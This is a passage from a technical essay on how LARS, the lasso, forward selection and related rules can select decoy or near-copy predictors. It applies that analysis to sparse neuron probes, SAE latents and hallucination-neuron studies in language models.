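Decoys also arise when an analyst adds derived predictors. Berwin Turlach, in the published discussion of *Least Angle Regression*, simulated a response from five of ten independent variables, each uniform between 0 and 1:

y = (x₁ − 0.5)² + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + a little noise

He then gave LARS the ten variables and all their squares and pairwise products. In each of 1,000 simulated data sets of 500 rows, LARS first selected the six pairwise products of x₂, x₃, x₄ and x₅, although none of these products is in the formula.

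Each of these products is a decoy. For example, x₂x₅ has a correlation of 0.65 with both x₂ and x₅. Since x₂ and x₅ are independent, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is 1.31, close to the 1.27 of the worked example. In a typical run, LARS needed 16 steps to find all the true terms.

The rejoinder published with "Least Angle Regression" reports that stopping by cross-validation, which tests each model on data held out from the fit, happens to work in this example. It keeps the model large enough that the true terms have entered and the products' coefficients have shrunk, but it no longer does so with ten times the noise variance. Using variables that run from −½ to ½ removes the problem. The product of two independent variables with mean 0 is uncorrelated with both of them, so it can't stand in for a combination of them. Analysts who multiply neuron activations together would do well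 to centre them first.

### A near-copy of one cause

How often a near-copy overtakes its original depends on the sample size and how close the copy is. Suppose the original causes the response and has a correlation of 0.5 with it. If the copy has a correlation of ρ with the original and no effect of its own, its correlation with the response is 0.5ρ.

With 200 samples, each of the two correlations with the response has a typical sampling error of about 0.05, which is far larger than the gap between them. But the errors are mostly shared, because a sample that flatters the cause flatters its copy too. What matters is the error in the gap, for which there is a standard normal approximation:

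| Correlation of cause and copy | Samples | True gap | Typical error in the gap | Copy enters first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.0195 | about 10% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.0087 | about 28% |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.0027 | about 3% |

In this example, reducing the error rate to 5 percent takes roughly 16/(1 − ρ) samples, or about 1,600 for a copy with correlation 0.99 and 16,000 for one with correlation 0.999. Having several copies raises the error rate. With five copies at 0.99, each with its own independent noise, the true cause enters first in only about one in five datasets of 200 samples.

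The irrepresentable condition holds here because regressing the copy on the cause gives a single coefficient, ρ, which is below 1. Zhao and Yu list this among the cases where the lasso recovers the right model given enough data. But the condition holds by a margin of only 1 − ρ, and a small margin makes recovery less likely in any given sample.

As with neurons 1 and 2 earlier, the first pick matters more in forward selection than in LARS. Once forward selection has fitted the copy at ρ = 0.99, the cause's covariance with the residual is only about 0.01. With 200 samples, an irrelevant predictor's covariance typically reaches 0.06 by chance, so the cause is hard to distinguish from irrelevant predictors. LARS usually adds the cause soon after the copy.

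In the discussion of *Least Angle Regression*, Sanford Weisberg added near-copies of nine of the ten predictors to the diabetes data. He made each copy by multiplying the original by 2.2 and rounding to the nearest whole number, so the copies contained no new information. On the original data, LARS with its usual stopping rule selected seven predictors, including blood pressure and the blood measurement S3. With the copies added, it selected eight. It selected the rounded blood pressure third and the original fifth. It also selected the rounded S3 fourth, but did not select the original S3.

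Both outcomes from the invented example appear here. LARS listed one original alongside its copy and omitted the other original. Weisberg concluded that LARS, or any other correlation-based method, "cannot be much better" than the standard methods at finding the active predictors. That seems too strong as a general claim, given the simulations below, but it is fair for near-copies.

### Why short lists are unstable

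Near-copies also make the selection unstable, and no sparse method can fully avoid this. Any method that applies the same rule to every column and keeps only one of two nearly identical columns, A and B, will keep A if A fits the response very slightly better. Swapping the values in the two columns barely changes the data, but the same rule must then keep B.

A method can avoid this in only a few ways. It can keep both columns, as ridge regression does. Ridge penalises squared coefficients and gives near-copies almost equal weights, so the exchange changes very little, but it also keeps every other predictor and produces no short list. Or a method can follow a fixed rule, such as always keeping the column with the lower number, which makes the list stable but no more likely to be right. The lasso has no such rule for exact copies. A coefficient of 0.4 on one of them adds the same penalty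 as 0.2 on each, and both give the same fit.

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, measured this instability in simulated data with 100 rows and 1,000 predictors. The predictors formed five groups of 200, each with one relevant predictor and within-group correlations from 0.8 to 0.99. The researchers ran each method on 100 random halves of each data set and scored how consistently it selected the same predictors. The plain lasso had the lowest median score of the five methods in their main comparison.

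The most consistent method was a variant that first runs the lasso on all the data, then penalises most heavily the predictors that received small or zero coefficients. Its selections were also very inaccurate, while the plain lasso was the second most accurate of the five methods. The paper promotes its own remedy, so its rankings deserve some caution, but the variant's consistency is easy to explain. Because its penalties are fixed, they favour the same predictor among near-copies every time, whether or not it is the right one.

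Choices that seem harmless can also change the selection. In the discussion of *Least Angle Regression*, Weisberg noted that the paper rescaled the predictors before forming squares and products for its larger diabetes model, from which LARS selected 15 terms. When he formed the squares and products before rescaling, LARS selected eight terms, only three of which were among the original 15.

### Nearly orthogonal predictors

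Zhao and Yu's condition and Tropp's both depend on which predictors are relevant, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Both papers therefore give a cruder test based on the correlations among the predictors. If m predictors are relevant, the condition is met if every pair of predictors has an absolute correlation below 1/(2m − 1). Zhao and Yu prove this for the lasso, and Tropp proves it for orthogonal matching pursuit. The bound is about 0.33 for two relevant predictors and about 0.05 for ten.

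The test is safe but pessimistic because it considers only the largest correlation. The pattern of correlations matters more than their size. If every pair of predictors has the same positive correlation, the irrepresentable condition holds no matter how close to 1 it is. With a common correlation of 0.9 and ten relevant predictors, the sum for each irrelevant predictor is at most 0.989. So a shared influence that raises all units equally, such as prompt length, would not by itself mislead the lasso in a large enough sample. The condition also holds when predictors are arranged in a line and their correlation fades steadily with distance.

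These guarantees can hold even when there are far more predictors than rows. Zhao and Yu show that, with normally distributed noise, the number of predictors can grow almost exponentially with the number of rows, as long as few predictors are relevant, their coefficients are not too small, and the irrepresentable condition holds.

Real data are rarely close to orthogonal, however, even when the underlying quantities are independent. If an analyst recorded 3,584 independent neurons on 450 prompts, the sizes in Tsatsos's data, the largest chance correlation among the six million or so pairs would be about 0.24. The crude test would then cover at most two relevant neurons.

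Another of Zhao and Yu's simulations shows how quickly chance correlations break the irrepresentable condition itself. They generated random correlation matrices equivalent to recording p independent predictors on only p rows, and checked the condition when all the true coefficients were positive:

| Predictors (and rows) | Condition holds, one eighth relevant | Condition holds, one half relevant |
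|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 33.8% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| 128 | 43.0% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% |

False discoveries can appear early on the lasso path even when the predictors are independent. At that stage the lasso has shrunk every coefficient, so much of each true cause's contribution is still in the residual. When there are many true causes, these leftover contributions together act like extra noise, and a few of the many irrelevant predictors will correlate with it by chance. Strengthening all the causes together doesn't help, because the leftover contributions grow in proportion.

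### Forward selection against LARS

Hemant Ishwaran's simulation in the discussion of *Least Angle Regression* compares the methods on independent and correlated predictors. Each dataset has 800 rows and 400 predictors, and the 105 relevant predictors form 15 clusters of seven neighbours. In the correlated version, adjacent predictors have a correlation of 0.9, which falls with distance. Both methods used Mallows' Cp, an estimate of prediction error that adds a fixed penalty for each predictor, to set the stopping point. The results are averages over 100 runs.

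| | LARS, independent | Forward selection, independent | LARS, correlated | Forward selection, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors selected | 211 | 136 | 100 | 129 |
| Share of selected that are irrelevant | 55% | 37% | 35% | 55% |
| Predictors misclassified, of 400 | 127 | 70 | 76 | 137 |
| Proportion of true signal recovered | 0.907 | 0.876 | 0.962 | 0.884 |

Forward selection makes about half as many mistakes as LARS when the predictors are independent, and nearly twice as many when they are correlated. The second result fits forward selection's reputation for discarding useful predictors that resemble one already chosen. But the layout of this simulation probably helps LARS, which tends to admit correlated predictors, because the neighbours of a relevant predictor are mostly relevant too. In the grouped data of Nouraie and colleagues, where one predictor in 200 is relevant,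 the same tendency would bring in mostly irrelevant ones.

Some of the mistakes are due to chance. In the independent version, the weakest relevant predictors have a correlation below 0.03 with the response, while an irrelevant predictor typically reaches 0.035 by chance. Other mistakes come from the stopping rule. Ishwaran blames Cp for making the LARS models too large, and the rejoinder in *Least Angle Regression* concedes that minimising Cp is bound to overestimate the best stopping point much of the time. Both versions satisfy the irrepresentable condition if we ignore chance correlations. But the condition guarantees only that some penalty will select the right predictors with enough data, and a rule designed for prediction may not find that penalty.

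Neither method is safer in general. LARS and the lasso do better when several correlated predictors all matter, and forward selection can do better when a few strong, nearly independent causes compete with a decoy. When there are few predictors and plenty of data, ordinary least squares selects better than all of them in the decoy example, because it gives the decoy a coefficient of zero. Zhao and Yu note that discarding small least-squares coefficients selects the right model as the data grows, without requiring the irrepresentable condition. This approach doesn't work when predictors outnumber rows. Trying every subset isn't practical either, because there are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten units from 4,096.

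### Why prediction can stay good

A wrongly selected feature often predicts well because it carries most of the same information as the true cause. The copy with a correlation of 0.99 explains 24.5 percent of the variance in the response, compared with 25 percent for the cause. The decoy alone explains 81 percent of the variance in the refusal score, more than the 50 percent explained by either true cause alone. A method that judges each step by its fit therefore can't detect these errors.

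Tropp bounds the reconstruction error of orthogonal matching pursuit when atoms are only weakly correlated. If the absolute dot products between any atom and any m others add up to at most 1/3, then for any signal the algorithm finds m atoms whose error is at most √(1 + 6m) times the smallest error possible with m atoms. The bound holds even if the algorithm picks none of the best atoms. For ten atoms the factor is 7.8, which Tropp calls "not small", so the approximation is guaranteed to be tolerable but not necessarily good.

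Prediction error is also of limited use for choosing between models. In the discussion of *Least Angle Regression*, David Madigan and Greg Ridgeway compared LARS, the lasso and forward stagewise regression on held-out diabetes data and found mean squared errors of 3,080, 3,083 and 3,083. In the rejoinder's test on the 64-predictor simulation, doubling the Cp penalty for each predictor cut the average number of steps from 31 to 15.5 and raised the error only slightly. Since prediction error hardly distinguishes a model from one twice its size, it provides little evidence about whether any particular predictor belongs.

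The one-predictor model, with its coefficient of 1.273, predicts well only while the decoy is correlated with x₁ and x₂. If new prompts made the decoy independent of both, this model's squared error would be 81 percent higher than that of always guessing the average score. The model with x₁ and x₂ would still be exact.

Weisberg makes a related point about the diabetes data, in which S3 and S4 are strongly correlated and LARS selects S3. If a therapy changed S4 but not S3, and the two became nearly uncorrelated in future patients, LARS could easily select a different set of predictors, even though the disease would arguably depend on the measurements in the same way as before. Similarly, two analysts who study the same network with different prompts could select different units.

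## Do sparse probes pick the wrong neurons?

The few units in a sparse probe often predict its label well, and other researchers have replicated this result. It is much less certain that these are the right units, because other units in the same network usually carry much of the same information.

No published study appears to have run LARS on a language model's activations, though other fields use it. For example, *Automated Constitutive Model Discovery by Pairing Sparse Regression Algorithms with Model Selection* (2025) applies it to materials modelling. The closest interpretability methods use the lasso or a similar method. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use sparse linear regression to find circuits of SAE latents. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) follows the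 lasso path over the units of a vision model to predict brain responses, then refits the selected units with ridge regression. The results on LARS therefore apply to a sparse probe only to the extent that its selection rule resembles LARS, and some rules do not resemble it at all.

### How a probe chooses its units

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared several rules for selecting neurons. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took neurons from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every input position separately. After selecting k neurons with each rule, they trained a new logistic regression on them.

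The simplest rule ranks neurons by mean difference:

sⱼ = (mean of neuron j on positive examples) − (mean of neuron j on negative examples)

The probe uses the k neurons with the largest absolute scores. For a yes-or-no label, this score is proportional to the neuron's covariance with the label. The F-statistic, another of the rules compared, also accounts for the spread within each class, and it ranks neurons in the same order as their absolute correlation with the label. LARS also starts by comparing absolute correlations, but it then computes a residual and compares again, whereas these rules choose all k neurons from the first comparison. A third rule, mutual information, can detect nonlinear relationships, but it also scores each neuron separately.

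Rules of this kind fill the probe with near-copies of the same neuron. Suppose a refusal neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with the refusal label. Ten near-copies have a correlation of 0.99 with the refusal neuron and no effect of their own. Another neuron, uncorrelated with these, also contributes to refusals and has a correlation of 0.4 with the label. If all twelve have the same variance, mean difference ranks the refusal neuron first, its ten copies next and the second contributor last. A ten-neuron probe chosen this way explains 36 percent of the variance in the label, no more than the refusal neuron alone.

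LARS also starts with the refusal neuron. As that neuron's coefficient rises, each copy's correlation with the residual stays just below the refusal neuron's, while the second contributor's correlation matches it when the coefficient reaches 0.2. With unlimited data, LARS never adds the copies. It ends with two neurons that explain 52 percent of the variance.

L1-penalised logistic regression is the common rule closest to LARS. It is the lasso with a yes-or-no response, and it fits all the neurons at once. In the fitted model, every selected neuron has the same absolute covariance with the residual (the label minus the predicted probability), and no other neuron has a larger one. The lasso version of LARS satisfies the same condition, so near-copies and decoys can mislead an L1 probe in the ways described in the previous section. The exact thresholds differ because logistic regression gives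 more weight to inputs on which its prediction is uncertain.

Adaptive thresholding works backwards from a probe fitted on many neurons. It keeps the neurons with the largest absolute coefficients, refits, and repeats until k remain. Each refit accounts for the other neurons still in the probe, but the method can lose near-copies if it shrinks the list too fast. Suppose two near-copies have coefficients of 0.3 each, where either alone would get 0.6, and two other neurons have 0.4 each. Cutting from four neurons to two in one step removes both copies, but cutting one neuron at a time removes one copy first, and the refit then gives the other a coefficient of 0.6.

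Gurnee and colleagues also used an exact search, which looks for the best set of k neurons and can prove when it has found that set. This avoids the mistakes that come from choosing one neuron at a time. In the earlier example of a decoy that blends two causes, an exact search for two units finds the true pair, but a search for one unit still picks the decoy because it explains more of the variance than either true cause alone. An exact search also picks a near-copy of a neuron over the original if the copy happens to fit the sample slightly better.

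Even the joint methods depended on mean difference. To save computation, Gurnee and colleagues first discarded all but the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, or half of a layer in the smallest model and a sixteenth in the largest. The exact search used only the top 50 and often reached its one-minute limit. A neuron that helps only in combination with others could be discarded before any joint method was applied.

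True forward selection is rarer because it requires so many fits. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, calculate that choosing 50 of the 768 neurons in one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, would require training about 38,400 separate probes. They avoid this by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the neurons' activations for each value of a grammatical attribute, such as past or present for tense. Deleting entries from the fitted means and covariances gives the probe for any subset of neurons, with no further training. They then add whichever neuron most improves the probe's predictions, one at a time, as in traditional forward selection but with likelihood in place of squared error.

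Across 36 languages, an average of 35 neurons gave a reasonable amount of the information about an attribute. But the method depends on the normal distribution fitting the neurons well. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found that the information this probe measures sometimes falls when a neuron is added. An extra neuron can't remove information, so the distribution must describe some neurons badly.

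| Rule | Does it take account of the other selected units? | Nearest relative | Likely result with many near-copies of one strong unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, F-statistic, mutual information | no | the first step of LARS, taken k units deep | lists the copies before weaker, independent units |
| L1-penalised logistic regression | yes | lasso version of LARS | keeps one or a few |
| Adaptive thresholding | yes, at each refit | backward elimination | splits the weight, and may drop several copies at once |
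| Exact search | yes | trying every subset | keeps whichever copy fits the sample best |
| Greedy probe with normal distributions | yes | forward selection, traditional rule | keeps whichever copy fits best, then moves on |

Recent work still uses rules from both ends of this table. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a neuron if its values on some languages overlap little with its values on the others, regardless of which other neurons it has kept. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) selects neurons with XGBoost, which builds 100 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it and scaled down by a factor of ten. This resembles a non-linear version of forward stagewise regression, so a copy of a neuron becomes much less useful once the trees have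 used the original.

### How much the rule matters for prediction

Gurnee and colleagues scored each rule by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it detects. They averaged the scores over models and concepts, using the best layer for each.

| Rule | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
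| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1-penalised logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |

The L1 rule scores lower than mean difference with one neuron but higher with three or more. Going from one neuron to eight adds 0.088 to the L1 rule's score but only 0.058 to mean difference's. Mean difference would show this smaller gain if it picked duplicate neurons, because a second copy adds little to a probe that already has the first. This evidence is indirect, though. The L1 rule leads by only 0.016 at eight neurons, so an analyst who cared only about prediction could reasonably use mean difference, which is faster.

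The score of 0.755 for eight random neurons is more worrying for anyone who wants to identify the right ones. Information about most concepts must be spread widely enough that an arbitrary handful of neurons carries much of it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that choosing the smallest adequate set may leave out important neurons that are redundant on the probing data. They suggest removing the selected neurons and searching again to find the rest.

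Their interventions gave mixed results. Setting a single French-language neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised its prediction error on French text by 8 percent and left other languages almost unchanged. In the largest model, the increase was 0.2 percent. Removing individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, barely affected the model's answers to questions about those facts. They suggest that the model had computed the fact earlier and the neuron only responded to it, or that other neurons could take over. If the neuron only responded to the fact, the probe would have led to a causal error. If other neurons could take over, the neuron might contribute, but it would be wrong to give it sole credit.

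A high score can also lead researchers to assign the wrong concept to the right neuron. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations on the full text were on titles, and most of the rest were on section headings. Gurnee and colleagues had drawn the negative examples at random from all non-title text, so the probing data contained too few headings to reveal this.

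### Keeping groups of correlated neurons

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues used the elastic net for their probe in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) because the lasso tends to keep only one neuron from a correlated group. They expected some properties to depend on a few specialised neurons and others on whole groups, and wanted a probe that could find both.

The squared penalty pulls the coefficients of similar predictors together. When two predictors of unit length both have positive coefficients, the gap between the coefficients under squared-error loss is

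β₁ − β₂ = (c₁ − c₂) / (1 − ρ + λ₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are their correlations with the response, ρ is their correlation with each other and λ₂ is the weight of the squared penalty. For neurons 1 and 2 in the earlier LARS example, whose correlation with each other is 0.95, the gap is 0.20 without the penalty, 0.10 when λ₂ is 0.05, and 0.01 when λ₂ is 0.95. The penalty therefore needs to be at least comparable to 1 − ρ to make much difference.

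Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties to 0.00001. Their probe uses a logistic loss, so this value is not on the same scale as λ₂ in the formula. But raising the squared penalty from zero to this value changed accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so it may have done little to keep groups of correlated neurons together. If so, their elastic net probe behaved almost like a lasso.

Their tests show that a ranking may reveal little about where information lies. The probe predicted parts of speech from the neurons of an English-to-French translation model with 93.5 percent accuracy. When they set all but the top-ranked 10 percent of neurons to zero, accuracy fell to 69.8 percent, and with only the bottom 10 percent it fell to 15.8 percent. This gap seemed to support the ranking strongly, but it shrank when they trained a new probe on each subset, with accuracies of 89.1 percent for the top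 neurons and 80.6 percent for the bottom. The low-ranked neurons also held most of the information, but the first probe had given them little weight.

Much of the probe's accuracy could come from neurons that identify the word rather than its part of speech, because assigning each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6 percent without using the network.

The same researchers also tested whether the translation model needed the neurons that their probe ranked highly. They compared removing neurons in the probe's order with removing them in order of how closely each one matched some neuron in a separately trained model. Using the probe's order damaged translation less, so the best neurons for predicting grammar were evidently not the most important ones for translating.

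Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) later measured the redundancy directly in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They grouped the 9,984 neurons of BERT by the correlation between their values, then kept one neuron at random from each group. This let them discard 85 percent of the neurons in BERT, and 92 percent in XLNet, a similar model, without any loss of accuracy on a range of language tasks. The grouping threshold allowed correlations as low as about 0.3, so most of the discarded neurons were not near-copies of the ones kept. But a random neuron from each group worked as well as the full set, so good accuracy cannot show that a probe has chosen the right neuron from a group.

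### SAE latents as probe inputs

Sparse autoencoders might have solved this problem. If each latent tracked a single concept, a probe on latents would have fewer plausible stand-ins to choose from and should need less data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Its SAE probe took the latents with the largest mean difference, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to them. The paper compared this probe with five ordinary methods applied to the activations themselves, including logistic regression and XGBoost.

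The SAE probes beat these baselines on 2.2 percent of the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that adding SAE probes to the set of methods and picking the best one on validation data brought no gain on average, even with few examples or unbalanced classes. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

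Part of the earlier optimism seems to have come from weak baselines. When the SAE probe used each latent's maximum over the whole prompt instead of its value on the last token, it beat last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time. The win rate fell to 8.7 percent when the baseline could also use the whole prompt.

The individual latents are more informative than these overall scores. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent ranked a random AI text above a random human one 82 percent of the time. It fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and it predicted well because the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations had learned the same shortcut. No selection rule could have corrected this fault in the dataset, but the latent made it easier to notice.

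Another latent the probe found responded to mentions of a living room. Its ranking accuracy was 99 percent on the English prompts but fell to 64 percent on French versions, because it tracked an English expression rather than the general concept and did not respond to the French phrase.

In one case, a single latent also did better than the labels. It fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset marked as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences. The vote disagreed with the dataset's label on 25 percent of them, and on those the latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. A sparse probe can therefore follow a concept more closely than a dense probe that has learned the errors in its labels.

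### Hallucination neurons

The most detailed test of whether sparse probes find the right neurons concerns hallucination, in which a model confidently gives a false answer. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier looked for a small set of neurons that detects false statements and found none. Their probes kept improving as they used more neurons, up to about 1,024, and reached 90 percent accuracy at that size.

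In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported much sparser results for a related task, predicting whether a model's own answer is wrong. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always got wrong. They divided the size of each neuron's contribution to its layer's output by the size of that output. They then fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to these ratios and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, which made up less than 0.1 percent of each model's neurons.

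On new trivia questions, the selected neurons predicted hallucinations with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 percent for the same number of random neurons. They were also more accurate than random neurons on biomedical and web questions. On questions about invented things, they were more accurate in five of the six models, but in Llama 3.1 8B their accuracy was 43 percent, compared with 51 percent for random neurons.

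Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give way to a doubtful user and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons drive a general tendency to comply.

These interventions are stronger evidence than prediction alone, but they were not fully independent of the selection. The researchers chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours sets that can be suppressed without much damage, so the interventions may show fewer side effects than they would on a set chosen only for prediction.

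Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models in the original study, and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. Each model has 34 layers of 10,240 MLP neurons, or 348,160 candidates. They used 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). As in the original study, they drew training examples only from questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

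The probes still predicted hallucinations. The probe for Gemma ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 81 percent of the time on TriviaQA, 97 percent on BioASQ and 63 percent on NQ-Open, using nine, eight and four neurons. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower on all three. The paper says that two of these results exceed the original ones, but it compares different quantities. Its own margins are ranking accuracy minus the 50 percent expected by chance, while the original margins are classification accuracy minus the accuracy of random neurons. On classification accuracy, the new probes do better on BioASQ (92 percent against 71) and worse on TriviaQA (71 against 77) and NQ-Open (63 against 71). This comparison is also inexact, because the original probes were trained only on TriviaQA.

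### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues then applied five checks, each with a threshold beyond which they consider a claim about particular neurons doubtful:

1. Correlation: more than about 30 percent of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with some unselected neuron.
2. Stability: the selected sets overlap by less than 0.7 on average across at least five bootstrap resamples, which are new datasets drawn with replacement from the original rows. Overlap here means the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.
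3. Agreement between penalties: fewer than half of the selected neurons are among the top-ranked ones in a probe with an L2 (squared) penalty.
4. Intervention: suppressing the selected neurons has no more effect than suppressing random neurons from the same layers.
5. Agreement between datasets and models: separate searches select sets with almost no neurons in common.

The first three checks, run on Gemma, gave these results. The TriviaQA row comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

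| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Mean overlap between resamples | Also in the L2 top list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were closely correlated with at least one neuron outside the set. Chance can't explain this, because with 500 rows of independent, normally distributed values, the largest of 348,160 correlations would typically be about 0.21. But some of the correlation may come from the measure itself. Each neuron's contribution is divided by the size of its layer's total output, so when that total is small for an answer, the values of all the layer's neurons rise together. The check also covered only selected neurons, and unselected ones may have such close correlations just as often.

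A correlation of 0.7 alone poses little risk. In the earlier near-copy example with 200 samples, a copy with a correlation of 0.7 with the cause would rank above it about one time in a thousand. At 0.973, the highest correlation that Cavus and colleagues found, this would happen about one time in six, and more often with several such copies. The risk of selection error therefore varies widely among the 19 neurons.

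The overlap scores mean that two resamples typically agreed on six of the ten TriviaQA neurons, six or seven of the eight BioASQ neurons, and two or three of the four NQ-Open neurons. This instability makes any single selected neuron doubtful, but the selection is far from arbitrary, because two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one. The estimates are rough, since there were only five resamples and the sets are so small that one neuron changes the score considerably. BioASQ had the most stable selection even though all eight of its neurons were highly correlated with other neurons, so high correlation does not always produce much instability.

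The disagreement with the L2 ranking is the most striking result but perhaps the least informative. If a true cause should have a weight of 0.6 but has 19 near-copies, an L2 penalty gives each of the 20 neurons about 0.03, so all of them can rank below an isolated neuron with a weight of 0.05. The two lists would disagree even if the L1 probe had chosen the true cause. The disagreement confirms that the neurons are correlated, which the first check had already established, but it doesn't show which list is better.

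### What happened when the neurons were suppressed

For the fourth check, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero or doubled them, then measured the share of 500 questions the model answered correctly, averaged over five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
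| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The paper treats this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones, but the results support that only weakly. Suppression lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 12 questions in 500, while intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as intervening on the selected ones, and in the opposite direction. The reported significance tests compare suppression with the unchanged model, so they do not establish that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

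The direction of the effect is also hard to explain if these neurons cause hallucinations. Suppressing them should have made wrong answers less common or left accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell. Doubling them also lowered accuracy. General disruption to the model would explain both results, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for damage to its other abilities.

None of this refutes the original claim about compliance, because the new study did not measure compliance. It also intervened on fewer neurons (nine in Gemma, where the original proportion implies about 35), and a smaller set could well have a smaller effect.

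### Different neurons, similar predictions

In the fifth check, Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, its TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one, and its BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA set and MedGemma's BioASQ set shared three. The paper reports that such overlaps are extremely unlikely by chance, but it compares them with random draws from all 348,160 neurons. Two probes that tended to select neurons sensitive to answer length would also pass that test.

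The probes transferred better than the lists of neurons did. The NQ-Open probe ranked hallucinated BioASQ answers above correct ones 81 percent of the time, although the two searches had no neuron in common. Different neurons evidently carry enough of the same information to rank the answers. But the same probe scored only 54 percent when classifying them, probably because its cut-off suited the NQ-Open questions.

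Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons detect hallucinations but are not their only location. The evidence supports both conclusions for these two closely related models. It does not show which neurons are wrong, because nobody knows which ones a correct model would contain. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 recurred across question sets and in both models, so it is a reasonable candidate for closer study, but the researchers did not suppress it alone.

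The random neurons in the fourth check were also an easy comparison. They show the effect of intervening on unrelated parts of a layer, but the doubt raised by the first three checks concerns neurons that closely resemble the selected ones. Suppressing those similar neurons instead would help to distinguish a neuron that drives hallucinations from its near-copies. Cavus and colleagues propose this experiment but have not run it.

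## Does sparse decomposition of a single activation pick the wrong dictionary atoms?

Sparse decomposition can pick the wrong atoms even when the dictionary is exactly right. If the three units in the earlier decoy example are atoms of length 1 and the activation is d₁ + d₂, the decoy's dot product with the activation is 1.27, while each true atom's is 1. An encoder that keeps the two atoms with the largest dot products therefore keeps the decoy and drops one of the true atoms.

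A trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't have to score atoms this way, because it learns its encoder weights separately from its atoms. In this example, only the decoy has a component in the direction e, so an encoder can set the decoy's latent from that component alone, which is zero in d₁ + d₂. This works because the three atoms are linearly independent. SAE dictionaries usually have many more atoms than dimensions, so their atoms can't all be independent, and no single set of encoder weights is right for every activation.

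### Where LARS chooses the atoms

Older dictionary-learning methods alternate between finding a sparse code for each activation with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. The first step is a lasso problem, which LARS can solve. The documentation for *sklearn.decomposition.DictionaryLearning*, in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, lists LARS as the default solver for this step as of version 1.4. The alternative is coordinate descent, which adjusts one coefficient at a time, and the documentation recommends LARS for speed when the codes are sparse. It cites the online dictionary learning method of Mairal, Bach, Ponce and Sapiro (2009), which also uses LARS to solve the lasso problem.

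After learning the dictionary, scikit-learn switches by default to orthogonal matching pursuit to code new data. It allows each vector a tenth as many atoms as the vector has dimensions, or 76 atoms for an activation with 768 entries. An analyst who accepts the defaults therefore reports atoms chosen by a different selection rule from the one used to learn the dictionary.

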